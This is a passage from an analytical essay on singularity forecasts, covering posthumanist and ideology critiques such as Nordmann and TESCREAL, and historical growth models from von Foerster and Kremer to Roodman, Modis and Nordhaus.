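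Ferrando calls transhumanism "ultra-humanism" and says it does not challenge anthropocentrism, the treatment of human beings as the centre or measure of value. This is too strong as a claim about moral concern, because the Transhumanist Declaration also covers the well-being of animals. It is fairer as a claim about priorities, since transhumanists spend most of their effort on making humans more capable and say much less about what humans do to everything else.

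### What posthumanists make of the singularity

Hayles returned to the subject about a decade after her book in *H-: Wrestling with Transhumanism*, where she compares transhumanism to "an obsessive and very neurotic lover" whom she keeps trying to leave. She grants its supporters one important point, that humans and their tools have always shaped each other's development, a process she calls technogenesis. She also credits them with asking seriously where this is heading.

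She objects that the singularity doesn't fit the other things transhumanists want. When they write about cryonics, cloning or uploading, they assume that individuals will come through with their identities intact. But if nobody can foresee what follows the singularity, "we" have no grounds for expecting to be there. The objection is fair against enthusiasts who promise both the singularity and personal survival, but not against Vinge, who thought the singularity might end in human extinction.

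Hayles also asks who would be left behind, and turns to science fiction because novelists have to imagine a society around their inventions. In Nancy Kress's story "Beggars in Spain", a rich man pays for a daughter who never needs to sleep. She and the other Sleepless outperform ordinary people, who come to resent them. One of the Sleepless asks the daughter whether she would give money to a beggar, then to a hundred, then to a thousand. He wants to show that a society based on fair exchange breaks down once most people have nothing to offer the gifted few. She eventually answers with an "ecology of help", in which people assist those who can't repay them.

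Hayles says that transhumanists show a "conspicuous absence" of concern with such matters. That is true of some, but Hughes had been arguing for a guaranteed income and wide access to enhancement for years. The transhumanist IEET published a reply saying that she "gets off to a false start" in wondering why the movement was still growing, but agreeing that some transhumanists get carried away.

Posthumanists mostly do not see themselves as advocates of replacing humans with AI. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, the cultural theorist Herbrechter (2026) regards the idea that technology, and AI in particular, will replace humans as transhumanist, not posthumanist. Ferrando had already written that humans should not give up their primacy only to hand it to machines. A superintelligence that designs its own successors and needs nobody would still be the sovereign individual of humanism.

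Today's AI systems depend on others, as posthumanists would expect. They learn from text that millions of people wrote, and they run on chips and electricity that people supply. But this dependence does not prevent an intelligence explosion, since a system that relies on power stations could still out-think everyone who runs those stations. Posthumanists have good reason to distrust the image of a mind that needs nobody, but their reason is not evidence about how fast AI will improve.

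### Whether they are fair to humanism

In *The Hidden Religious Dimension of Posthumanism*, a sympathetic commentary on Ferrando, Wirtz (2021) accepts that Europeans and Americans denied full humanity to women, slaves and many others, but doubts that the idea of the human required this. He thinks these people were wrongly excluded from a concept that should have covered everyone from the start, and that humanists could correct the error. He adds that posthumanists object to opposed pairs but have set up a new one, bad old humanism and good posthumanism.

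Braidotti's text partly supports the charge. She quotes the critic Tony Davies's remark that all humanisms so far "have been imperial". But she also says that humanism has supported great hopes of freedom, and describes how de Beauvoir built a feminism on it. Posthumanists can reply that chance alone does not explain an error repeated for centuries, always to the advantage of the same people.

Campaigners widened the category of the human, so exclusion cannot be built into it. But the posthumanists are still right about something narrower, which is that any test based on ability will exclude someone. Buchanan's threshold of moral reasoning, for example, leaves out newborn babies and some people with severe mental disabilities, as well as all or nearly all animals.

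### Whether they need the values they attack

Wirtz argues that critics who reject the inclusive idea of humanity undermine their own complaint that some people have been treated as less than human, because such treatment is wrong only if those people are entitled to better. Movements for women's rights, racial equality and independence from colonial rule all appealed to that idea of humanity. He would rather add specific rights for animals and robots than give up human rights.

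Jansen and colleagues report that some of the strongest versions of this objection come from Black and anti-colonial thinkers. Frantz Fanon wrote that the colonised "thing" becomes a man as it frees itself, and he wanted a new humanity rather than an end to the category of the human. The philosopher Lewis Gordon argued in the 1990s that only the dominant group is in a position to move beyond humanism, since its own humanity was never in doubt. Zakiyyah Iman Jackson adds that posthumanists neglected Black scholars' earlier criticisms of "Man".

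Wolfe replies that he shares many humanist values but objects to the concepts that humanists use to defend them. Braidotti likewise calls her ideals of justice and respect for diversity "perfectly compatible with the best humanist values". Herbrechter (2024), in *Critical Posthumanism Ten Years On*, accepts that critical posthumanism grew partly out of the humanist tradition. These replies answer the charge of contradiction, but if the values stay, posthumanism is a reform of humanism, and the prefix "post-" overstates the break. Haraway now calls "post-" more of a problem than a help, and jokes that she prefers "compost", since humans live and decay among other species.

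### What they would have anyone do

Susen questions Braidotti's use of "we". If it includes animals, seeds, cells and machines, then "subject" no longer refers to anything in particular. If it includes only humans, they are not all becoming posthuman together, since class, sex and wealth still divide them. He also fears that treating all species as equals would give human rights no more weight than the supposed rights of any other living thing, and he argues that nobody can explain moral responsibility without describing what is distinctive about humans. Wirtz similarly argues that only humans can be asked to stop damaging the climate.

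Posthumanists can answer part of this objection by separating duties from worth. An adult has duties that a baby lacks, but is not worth more. Humans could likewise have a special responsibility for the planet without being its most important inhabitants. Herbrechter also warns other posthumanists against confusing individuality with individualism. We can still hold a person to account even if they depend on others for everything.

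Posthumanism is harder to apply when interests conflict. If a health ministry could wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria, it would save hundreds of thousands of children a year. Someone who ranks humans first can easily decide whether the ministry should do it, and so can someone who counts suffering. The posthumanist ideas that "we are all in this together" and that we should value different ways of living don't settle the question. Posthumanists do support definite causes, such as disarmament and better treatment of animals, but they need another principle to choose between them when they can't pursue them all.

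## The critique of singularity forecasts as ideology

Some critics care less about whether singularity forecasts are true than about how people use them. They call the forecasts ideology, meaning ideas that spread because they suit powerful people and hide awkward questions. These critics usually argue that the forecasts are false, serve the interests of the people who make them, and distract everyone else from present problems. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because a forecast can benefit its author and still come true.

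| Charge | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The forecasts are false | Measurements of progress, or a reason why the technology cannot work | The forecasters' motives, or the history of their ideas |
| They serve their authors | Signs that forecasters would say something else if they had nothing to gain | The bare fact that they gain |
| They distract | Signs that money or attention left a present problem that deserved it more | The bare fact that people talk about the future |

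Thorstad's arguments about growth support only the charge of falsehood. The critics below mostly make the other two.

### Nordmann's "if" and "then"

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann wrote about nanotechnology, from which enthusiasts expected immortality and mind-reading machines. He noticed that discussions of these technologies often began with a cautious "if" and ended with an urgent "then". Someone suggests that a technology might become possible, describes a moral problem it would cause, and then asks people to prepare for the problem as though the technology were on its way, without giving any new reason to expect it.

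It's reasonable to say that if we could ever stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Nordmann objects to the version of this argument in which anyone who doubts that research will soon stop ageing is already complicit in murder. He contrasts this with global warming, where people first convinced themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, without asking ethicists to prepare for life under water.

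Nordmann blames opponents of enhancement as much as its supporters, because a long argument against immortality also makes immortality seem closer. He considers ethical concern a scarce resource. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) give the example of ethicists debating the privacy of thoughts while paying little attention to deep-brain stimulation, which already helped patients with Parkinson's disease and could also alter their moods and personalities.

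One of Nordmann's own examples shows how hard it is to tell which futures are too remote to discuss. In 2002 paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits a minute by concentrating, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that if this pace of improvement continued, they might reach the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from such devices to anything like the communication of thoughts.

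The workshop's predicted date was too early, but in 2023 a Stanford team used brain implants to decode a paralysed woman's attempts to speak at 62 words a minute, about two-fifths of the speed of conversation. In 2025 Stanford researchers and their colleagues decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent accuracy, and tested a mental password to protect private thoughts. The privacy of thoughts became a practical problem within sixteen years of Nordmann and Rip's article. They could still reply that engineers dealt with the problem when it arose, without needing all the earlier philosophy.

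Nordmann's treatment of AI has aged worse. Bostrom had written in 2006 that anyone who imagined 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption. Nordmann thought this wrongly shifted the burden of proof onto doubters, as creationists do when they demand absolute proof of evolution. Bostrom's caution now looks sensible. Nordmann also says we can recognise the scenarios worth discussing because they "underwrite currently funded research". Companies now raise money expressly to build superhuman AI, so by Nordmann's own test it is worth discussing now.

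He still allows philosophers to ask who we would choose to be if we could redesign ourselves, as long as nobody mistakes the question for a forecast. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* goes further and argues that speculation can reveal values and questions that would otherwise go unnoticed.

### Whether everyday innovation has slowed

Nordmann also argues that the forecasts are false. In *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008), he compares his life with his grandmother's. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent in those years. Nordmann, who was born in 1956, had seen the spread of computers and the contraceptive pill, but he thought that little had come of the moon landings and that nanotechnology had not affected his life.

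Nordmann's comparison depends on which inventions he counts. One reader answered with a long list of changes since 1957, including MRI scans, satellite navigation and email. Nordmann is also wrong to say that deaths from stroke had continued almost unabated, since the age-adjusted death rate from stroke in the United States fell by about three-quarters between 1960 and 2006.

His evidence still counts against Kurzweil's claim that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, because a change that large should be obvious in daily life. An intelligence explosion could begin after a long period of slow progress, so the evidence doesn't count against that possibility.

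Nordmann has a better explanation of why exaggerated forecasts go unchallenged. Experts are sceptical of bold claims in their own fields, but in a project that combines biology, computing and physics, each must take the others' claims on trust. They all want the project funded, so nobody has much reason to object. This could happen even if every researcher were honest.

### Transhumanism as a secular religion

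Other critics think the forecasts appeal to people for religious reasons. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci compares the writings of Kurzweil and Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world. He finds people in both who feel out of place in the present world, expect a perfect one to replace it, and hope to enter it in purified bodies. For Moravec, the new world is cyberspace and the new body is a machine or a program. Geraci adds that such promises bring prestige and funding to robotics.

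Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish thought at Arizona State University, argued in "Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith" (2012) that transhumanists turn religious hopes, such as victory over death, into secular ones and expect technology to provide the salvation that believers expect from God. Nordmann had already accused the research project on transhumanism that she led at the university of sliding from "if" to "then", because it asked whether the movement would bring a golden age or an apocalypse.

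Singularity forecasts do resemble religious prophecy, but the resemblance does not make them false. In 1939 Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a single bomb might destroy a whole port. The warning resembled a prophecy of fire from heaven, and it was correct. Some opponents of climate policy call environmentalism a religion because it has a lost paradise, a sin and a coming punishment, but that resemblance is not evidence about whether the climate is warming.

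The comparison provides some indirect evidence. Many groups have expected the present age to end soon, and all have been wrong. Followers of the American preacher William Miller, for example, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. If we knew nothing else about the singularity, that record would be a good reason to doubt it. But we can also examine how AI systems work and how fast they improve, while Miller's followers had no similar way to study the Second Coming. The fear of death might also make people who predict a singularity overconfident, so we should give more weight to their arguments than to how sure they feel.

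The religious reading also fits opposite forecasts, so it can't help us judge which of them, if any, is right. Kurzweil expects something like heaven, while Yudkowsky, who once hoped to bring about the singularity by 2010, now expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Both forecasts fit the pattern because religions have visions of paradise and of doom.

In response, Ozy Brennan points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in it. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' own language to twentieth-century theological disputes about Christian ideas of the end times, so if religious ancestry discredited an idea, it would discredit their criticism too.

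### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, make the most ambitious version of the ideology charge in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmists want minds to spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists here are the community around LessWrong, who try to train themselves to reason better. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future.

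Gebru and Torres want to explain why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Eugenicists, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, developed transhumanism.
2. The other six movements grew out of transhumanism or share many of its members, ideas and funders.
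3. People from these movements supplied much of the motive and early money for AGI.
4. The eugenicists' prejudices, including their habit of ranking people by intelligence, survive in these movements and influence the AI systems that result.
5. Talk of saving humanity lets AI companies avoid responsibility for the harm they are already doing.

Transhumanism does have a historical link to eugenics. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* notes that Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The guide also reports that Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute and helped fund the AI company DeepMind. It adds that Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who was later convicted of fraud, invested $500 million in Anthropic through his companies, out of the $704 million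 Anthropic raised within a year.

There is also evidence of prejudice among transhumanists. Members of the extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence in the 1990s, and in 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist message he had sent to it in 1996. These messages matter in judging the people who wrote them, but they don't show that those people caused the bias in present AI systems, since a system can also learn prejudice from the text its developers collect. To support that claim, Gebru and Torres would need to show that companies outside the TESCREAL bundle build fairer systems.

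*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the paper, presents the paper's safety argument, which does not depend on this history. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a definite purpose, but a system meant to do everything has none, so nobody can design a complete test for it. This is a serious problem, though evaluators can still test a general system for particular dangers, such as helping someone make a weapon.

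### Guilt by association

Brennan agrees that the seven movements share assumptions that outsiders often miss, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. But people can share assumptions without sharing beliefs. A medieval peasant would notice that American Republicans and Democrats both want elections and free speech, but would learn little about what they disagree on. Brennan also knows effective altruists who worry about AI but reject transhumanism.

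Gebru and Torres place both Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen in the TESCREAL bundle. Yudkowsky wants to halt the development of superintelligence, while Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, quotes Torres's answer that effective altruists and accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. That may be true of the distant future, but a government deciding whether to ban an AI project needs to know about the disagreement.

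The bundle of beliefs therefore explains the beginning of the AGI race better than its present course. People with these beliefs founded and funded several of the leading companies when few others took AGI seriously. The beliefs aren't needed to explain Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment in OpenAI in 2023, because a company without them would also invest in a product that had gained 100 million users in two months.

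### Voluntary enhancement and state coercion

When accused of eugenics, transhumanists reply that they want people to choose for themselves. California's eugenics programme, which began in 1909, forcibly sterilised about 20,000 people. Someone who takes a drug to improve their own memory does nothing like this. The worst features of the old eugenics were its coercion and its contempt for the people it harmed.

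In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation with Gebru, Torres accepts the distinction between "liberal" and authoritarian eugenics but argues that a liberal programme would restrict freedom in practice. That is plausible where parents choose for their children. Denmark has offered every pregnant woman screening for Down's syndrome since 2004, and more than 95 per cent of those who receive a diagnosis choose an abortion. No law requires this, but a near-unanimous choice can pressure anyone who would choose differently, especially if support for disabled children declines as their numbers fall. Critics could test this by asking parents whether they felt free to refuse and tracking what governments spend on disabled people. The worry hardly applies to adults who enhance only themselves, and it has no bearing on whether a singularity is coming.

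### Becker and the politics of salvation

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that technology billionaires believe in an ideology of technological salvation. He says this ideology reduces the world's problems to technical ones, makes the growth of their companies look like a moral duty, and promises an escape from limits, including death.

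Becker spends much of the book arguing that the promised future will not arrive. He points out that Mars has poisonous soil, dangerous radiation and no breathable air, so Earth would be a better place to live even after an asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs. This is a strong argument against Mars as a refuge, but it doesn't transfer to AI, where the obstacles are different and progress has been much faster. His political complaint would stand even if an AI project succeeded, because a technology that works can still give a few people too much power.

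*Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* describes a similar tradition that treats technology as a way out of political and ethical conflict. Jaiswal likewise observes that hunger and climate change do not persist simply because we lack intelligence. Jaiswal's point holds for conflicts of interest, since greater intelligence cannot make a landlord and a tenant want the same rent. But technology sometimes makes a conflict easier to settle. Brennan's examples include the Green Revolution's new crops, which helped make famine rare, and cheaper solar power.

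### Who gains, and what gets less attention

In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru calls the bundle a "secular religion" that suits billionaires because, under it, their duty is to save future humanity rather than give up their wealth or treat their workers better. Critics most often cite Elon Musk, who signed a public call in 2023 to pause the training of powerful AI and launched his own AI company within months.

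This behaviour is suspicious, but other cases suggest motives besides self-interest. Yudkowsky was writing about the singularity before Thiel's money arrived, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Self-interest is probably a better explanation of why some ideas spread than of why people hold them. If rich people fund only the forecasters whose conclusions they like, those forecasters will become influential even if they are all sincere.

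The charge of distraction is easier to test. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments, published in 2025, in which 10,800 people read headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, which already concerned them more. This is good evidence that the public can worry about both at once. Funding does involve a trade-off, because money a foundation spends on one problem is not available for the other.

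Gebru and Torres can point to present harms that need money and attention. According to Globaia's guide, Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI's filters. The guide also reports that investors walked away from Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, because they thought large companies had made it obsolete, although the large models performed poorly in those languages. The Lesan AI case is evidence of diversion, since money left a useful project. But the investors were responding to exaggerated claims about existing products, not to a forecast of the singularity.

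Torres thinks longtermism makes neglect of this kind almost inevitable. Bostrom estimated that the reachable universe could hold 10⁵⁸ future digital people. If each counts as much as someone alive today, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ is worth 10¹⁸ lives, over a hundred million times the present population. Almost any sacrifice would then seem justified. Brennan replies that philosophers in these movements mostly treat such results as paradoxes to solve, and that people who work on AI risk think the danger is large and close.

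Their case does not depend on astronomical numbers. A 1 per cent chance of a disaster that kills a billion people amounts to 10 million expected deaths, about as many as malaria causes in sixteen years. Whether to spend money on preventing it then depends on how many expected deaths the money would avert, compared with spending it on bed nets. Brennan concludes that Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about facts. Whether someone calls the work urgent or a distraction depends on whether they expect AI to threaten humanity within thirty years. Nordmann hoped to judge these visions without deciding how likely they were, but nobody can tell how much harm a distraction does without deciding that.

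## Does the historical record of growth point to a singularity?

The long record of population and economic growth offers a way to judge singularity forecasts without predicting any particular invention. If growth has sped up for thousands of years, another acceleration would continue the trend, and the steady growth of the past century would be the exception. This argument depends on the quality of the old data and on whether the causes of the acceleration still operate.

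### The doomsday equation

In 1960 the journal *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted them with the formula

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The bracket reaches zero, and *N* becomes infinite, 87 per cent of the way through 2026, which is 13 November. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was partly a joke. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) points out that it was also von Foerster's birthday.

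Most animals compete for food and space, so their numbers grow more slowly as they become crowded. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people differ because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population is better at keeping its members alive. The growth rate then rises with population, which produces hyperbolic growth. In their formula, each doubling takes about half the time that remains before the final date.

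| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For three decades the formula's predictions were, if anything, too low. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that they were more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and that population fell below them only from about 1993.

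The fit failed because people had fewer children. The average woman had 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). One explanation he cites is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Population growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 per cent a year and has since fallen by about half. The United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, according to The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026).

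Past data do not determine the date of the singularity very precisely. A physics blog, *End of the world in 2026?*, finds that a date of about 2100 also fits reasonably well with an exponent of 1.17 instead of 0.99. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, puts the date at 2052, give or take ten years, and interprets it as a change to a different kind of growth.

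### Kremer's explanation

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer gave the pattern a firmer basis with a model that combines two old ideas. The first is that a larger population has more inventors, and since any number of people can use an invention at once, everyone's technology improves faster. The second comes from Thomas Malthus, who thought that when people produce more food, the population grows until they are living at subsistence again.

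Let *A* be the level of technology and *P* the population, and suppose that output is *AP*^*α*, with *α* below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per person is then *AP*^(*α*−1). If this always returns to subsistence, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports 1/(1 − *α*) per cent more people, or 2 per cent if *α* is one half. Now suppose that every person has the same small chance of inventing something, so that technology grows at a rate *cP*. Population then grows at the rate

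*cP*/(1 − *α*).

In Kremer's model, the growth rate is proportional to population, which produces hyperbolic growth almost identical to von Foerster's. Kremer also checked the mechanism against a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated several populations, and his theory predicts that the larger ones would advance faster. By about 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa together had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. The few people cut off on Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out.

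That is good evidence that population size mattered, though with so few cases, differences in crops, animals and climate could explain much of the ranking. In the model, once fertility falls and people use better technology to become richer instead of more numerous, new ideas no longer produce more inventors in the same way.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, looked at economic output instead of population and proposed a different pattern of growth. In a 2000 paper, he described history as a sequence of exponential growth modes, each much faster than the one before.

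| Growth mode | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 280 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |

If a new growth mode brought a speed-up of similar size, the economy would double in between three weeks and three months. Hanson's paper suggested a doubling time measured in days. *Are We Nearing A Dramatic Moment In Economic History?* also puts the doubling time since the Second World War at 15 years, and describes the next step as the economy doubling before Christmas.

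Hanson's version of the singularity involves a real discontinuity, a jump in the growth rate, whereas growth on a hyperbolic curve accelerates continuously. But he bases the size of the next jump on only two earlier ones, and we cannot learn from past growth rates what would cause it. Nor can we work out the timing of a jump from the growth rate before it. For example, the doubling time of the foraging economy would not have been enough to predict when farming would begin.

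### Roodman's model

David Roodman developed the most careful version of the hyperbolic argument while working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) uses estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The estimates run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (calculated as 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400) to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

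He shows why economists should expect growth to accelerate if societies reinvest in everything, including technology. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and education doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4 units. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so in the next generation each input grows from 2 units to 6. Output rises to 36 units, a ninefold increase, compared with fourfold in the first generation.

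Standard models avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of investment. Roodman instead lets the growth rate depend on the size of the economy, *y*, and adds random shocks for events like plagues and wars. Without the shocks and some smaller terms, the growth rate is *sy*^*B*, where *s* is a constant. If *B* is above zero, the economy eventually becomes infinite. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, so the growth rate doubles each time the economy becomes about three and a half times as large.

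The model's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. Under the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure holds only if the model's form is correct, so it is not the chance that the world will avoid a singularity.

Roodman does not believe the model's prediction of infinite output, and he reports a test that counts against the model. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data and simulated what would follow. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in roughly nine-tenths or more of the simulations, so the Industrial Revolution looks like a break from the earlier pattern. The last four output figures, all since 1990, were unusually low compared with the simulations.

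This recent slowness delays the projected date by about 20 years. On a curve of this kind, the time left before infinity is 1 ÷ (*B* × the current growth rate). To reach infinity in 2047, the world economy would have had to be growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. It had doubled in the previous 19 years, which is about 3.7 per cent a year. Putting that rate into the formula gives 50 years, or about 2069.

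Roodman adds that his equations let new ideas spread instantly, when in fact they take time to spread, and that this delay alone would prevent infinite output. The economy might also run short of something essential. When he added natural resources to a simulation, output rose sharply, used up the resources and then collapsed. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. If growth accelerates again, he thinks AI is the most plausible cause.

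### How reliable the ancient figures are

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found that Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE seem to derive from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. A good fit to these figures may reflect a historian's guesses more than actual ancient growth.

He also ran a regression on population data up to 1700 to see whether larger populations grew faster. His estimate of the exponent that Roodman calls *B* ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for ordinary exponential growth. Garfinkel thinks a single transition around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a hyperbola. Part of the early acceleration may have been a fluke of geography, since potatoes and maize from the Americas fed many more people in Europe and Asia after 1500.

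Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepted in the comments that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too unreliable to use, and illustrated how much depends on them. If population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000 times. Nobody thinks it grew that much, so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between the year 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which is quite plausible. An error of about a factor of two in the population of the Roman era could remove the evidence that growth accelerated between the farming and industrial revolutions.

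Christiano still preferred continuous acceleration, because a model with separate revolutions needs more adjustable numbers and because growth clearly did accelerate after 1500, where the data are better. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same in those data. He also thought the differences between foraging, farming and industrial societies were large enough to make separate stages believable. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth.

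The overall acceleration survives Garfinkel's criticism. If there were about 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 450 million in 1500, population doubled about every 1,700 years on average. Even if the first figure were wrong by a factor of ten, the average doubling time would still be over a thousand years. The population of 1960, when von Foerster was writing, doubled in about four decades. Nobody knows whether growth sped up smoothly or in a few jumps, and forecasts of a singularity date depend on that.

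### Kurzweil's chart of milestones

Kurzweil extends the record beyond economics with the milestones he uses to support his law of accelerating returns. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis represents ten times as many years. The points fall close to a straight line that runs towards the present.

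The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who collected the data, complains in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that Kurzweil presented them as 15 independent lists of events when many were not. Only one list, Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", ran from the Big Bang to the present with its own dates. Modis had added the dates to another, and a third consisted of his own guesses, influenced by the other lists. One came from a biology professor's class assignment on the internet. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was an average of 13 of the others. Most of the specialists also covered only their own period, so some periods received far more milestones than others.

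Another problem is that people remember the recent past in more detail. Someone listing the notable events of her life might name her birth 50 years ago, her wedding 20 years ago, a new job three years ago and a burst pipe last month. The gaps shrink towards the present and would fall near a straight line on Kurzweil's chart, but her life is not approaching a singularity. A list of historical milestones compiled in 1900 would likewise have seemed to converge on 1900.

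This bias can't explain the whole pattern, since life existed for billions of years before the first city or computer. But it is strongest at the recent end of the chart, the part that matters most for a forecast.

Modis argues that all natural growth follows an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. His curve fitted the milestones slightly better than an exponential did, though he thinks the data are too uncertain to put much trust in either fit. *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* reports that he placed the curve's midpoint, where acceleration ends, at about 1990.

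The exponential and logistic curves predict different dates for the next milestones. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis says the exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none occurred. The logistic curve puts the next one at about 2033, perhaps a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biology. This isn't a fair test, because people don't agree on what counts as a milestone. A supporter of Kurzweil could count the smartphone or the breakthroughs in deep learning, and no rule would exclude them.

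He also seems too confident in S-curves. His 2006 examples included world population, for which he gave a ceiling of 9 billion, and American oil production. The United Nations now expects population to pass that ceiling by more than a billion, and shale drilling later raised American oil output well above its old peak. Growth in a finite world must level off eventually, but it is hard to predict the level from the early part of the curve.

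### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) looked for signs of a singularity in modern statistics. He defines a singularity as economic growth above 20 per cent a year. Whether growth reaches that rate depends on how easily producers can replace workers and other inputs with information capital, meaning computers, software and similar equipment.

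Economists measure how easily computers can replace workers with the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, workers remain a bottleneck, and better computers eventually make little difference to growth. If it is above 1, computers take over more and more of production. The economy then consists largely of computers that help make better computers, and growth accelerates even if the technology improves at a constant rate. In Nordhaus's example, with an elasticity of 1.25 and computers improving by 10 per cent a year, growth looks ordinary for decades and becomes explosive after about 70 years. In the final stage, output follows the same equation as Kurzweil's double exponential, so it never becomes infinite.

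Quiggin's knife-edge raised the same question about consumers. Nordhaus tested this with data on American spending from 1929 to 2012 and found that people spent a slightly smaller share of their money on the goods whose prices fell fastest. This slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage point a year. His other six tests concern production.

| What Nordhaus measured | Sign of an approaching singularity | What he found |
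|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labour | Elasticity above 1 | About 1, too close to call |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Highest in the 1950s, much lower since 1970 |
| Capital's share of national income | Rising towards 100 per cent | Rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital compared with output | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100 per cent | Rising, but still far from dominant |
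| Productivity outside the computer industries | Rising fast, if official figures miss the gains from computing | No broad rise up to 2014 |

In Nordhaus's tests, only the rising shares of capital and of information capital pointed towards a singularity. He extended both trends and concluded that it was about a century or more away. The final version appeared in an economics journal (Nordhaus, 2021). According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nordhaus also tested wages and the price of capital goods. Wages should rise faster as a singularity approaches, but they were rising more slowly, and the price of capital goods was falling only slowly outside computing.

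These results are strong evidence that no economic singularity was under way by the mid-2010s, but much weaker evidence about the next hundred years. This is because Nordhaus extended the trends in capital at their current pace, while the hypothesis he was testing is that such trends speed up.

### How much warning the statistics would give
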